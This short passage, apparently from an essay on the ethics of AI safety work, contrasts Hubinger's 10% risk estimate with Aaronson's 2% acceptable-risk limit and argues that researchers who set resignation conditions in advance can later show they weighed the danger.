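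Hubinger's post sets no limit on the risk he would accept. His 10% is an estimate of the risk, whereas Aaronson's 2% was the most he might accept. A researcher who had written down in advance what would make them resign, such as a higher estimate or a broken safety commitment, could later show that they had been weighing the danger all along. Without such a limit, a researcher could offer the same defence at 20% or 50%, and a later judge could not tell whether any level of danger would have been too much.
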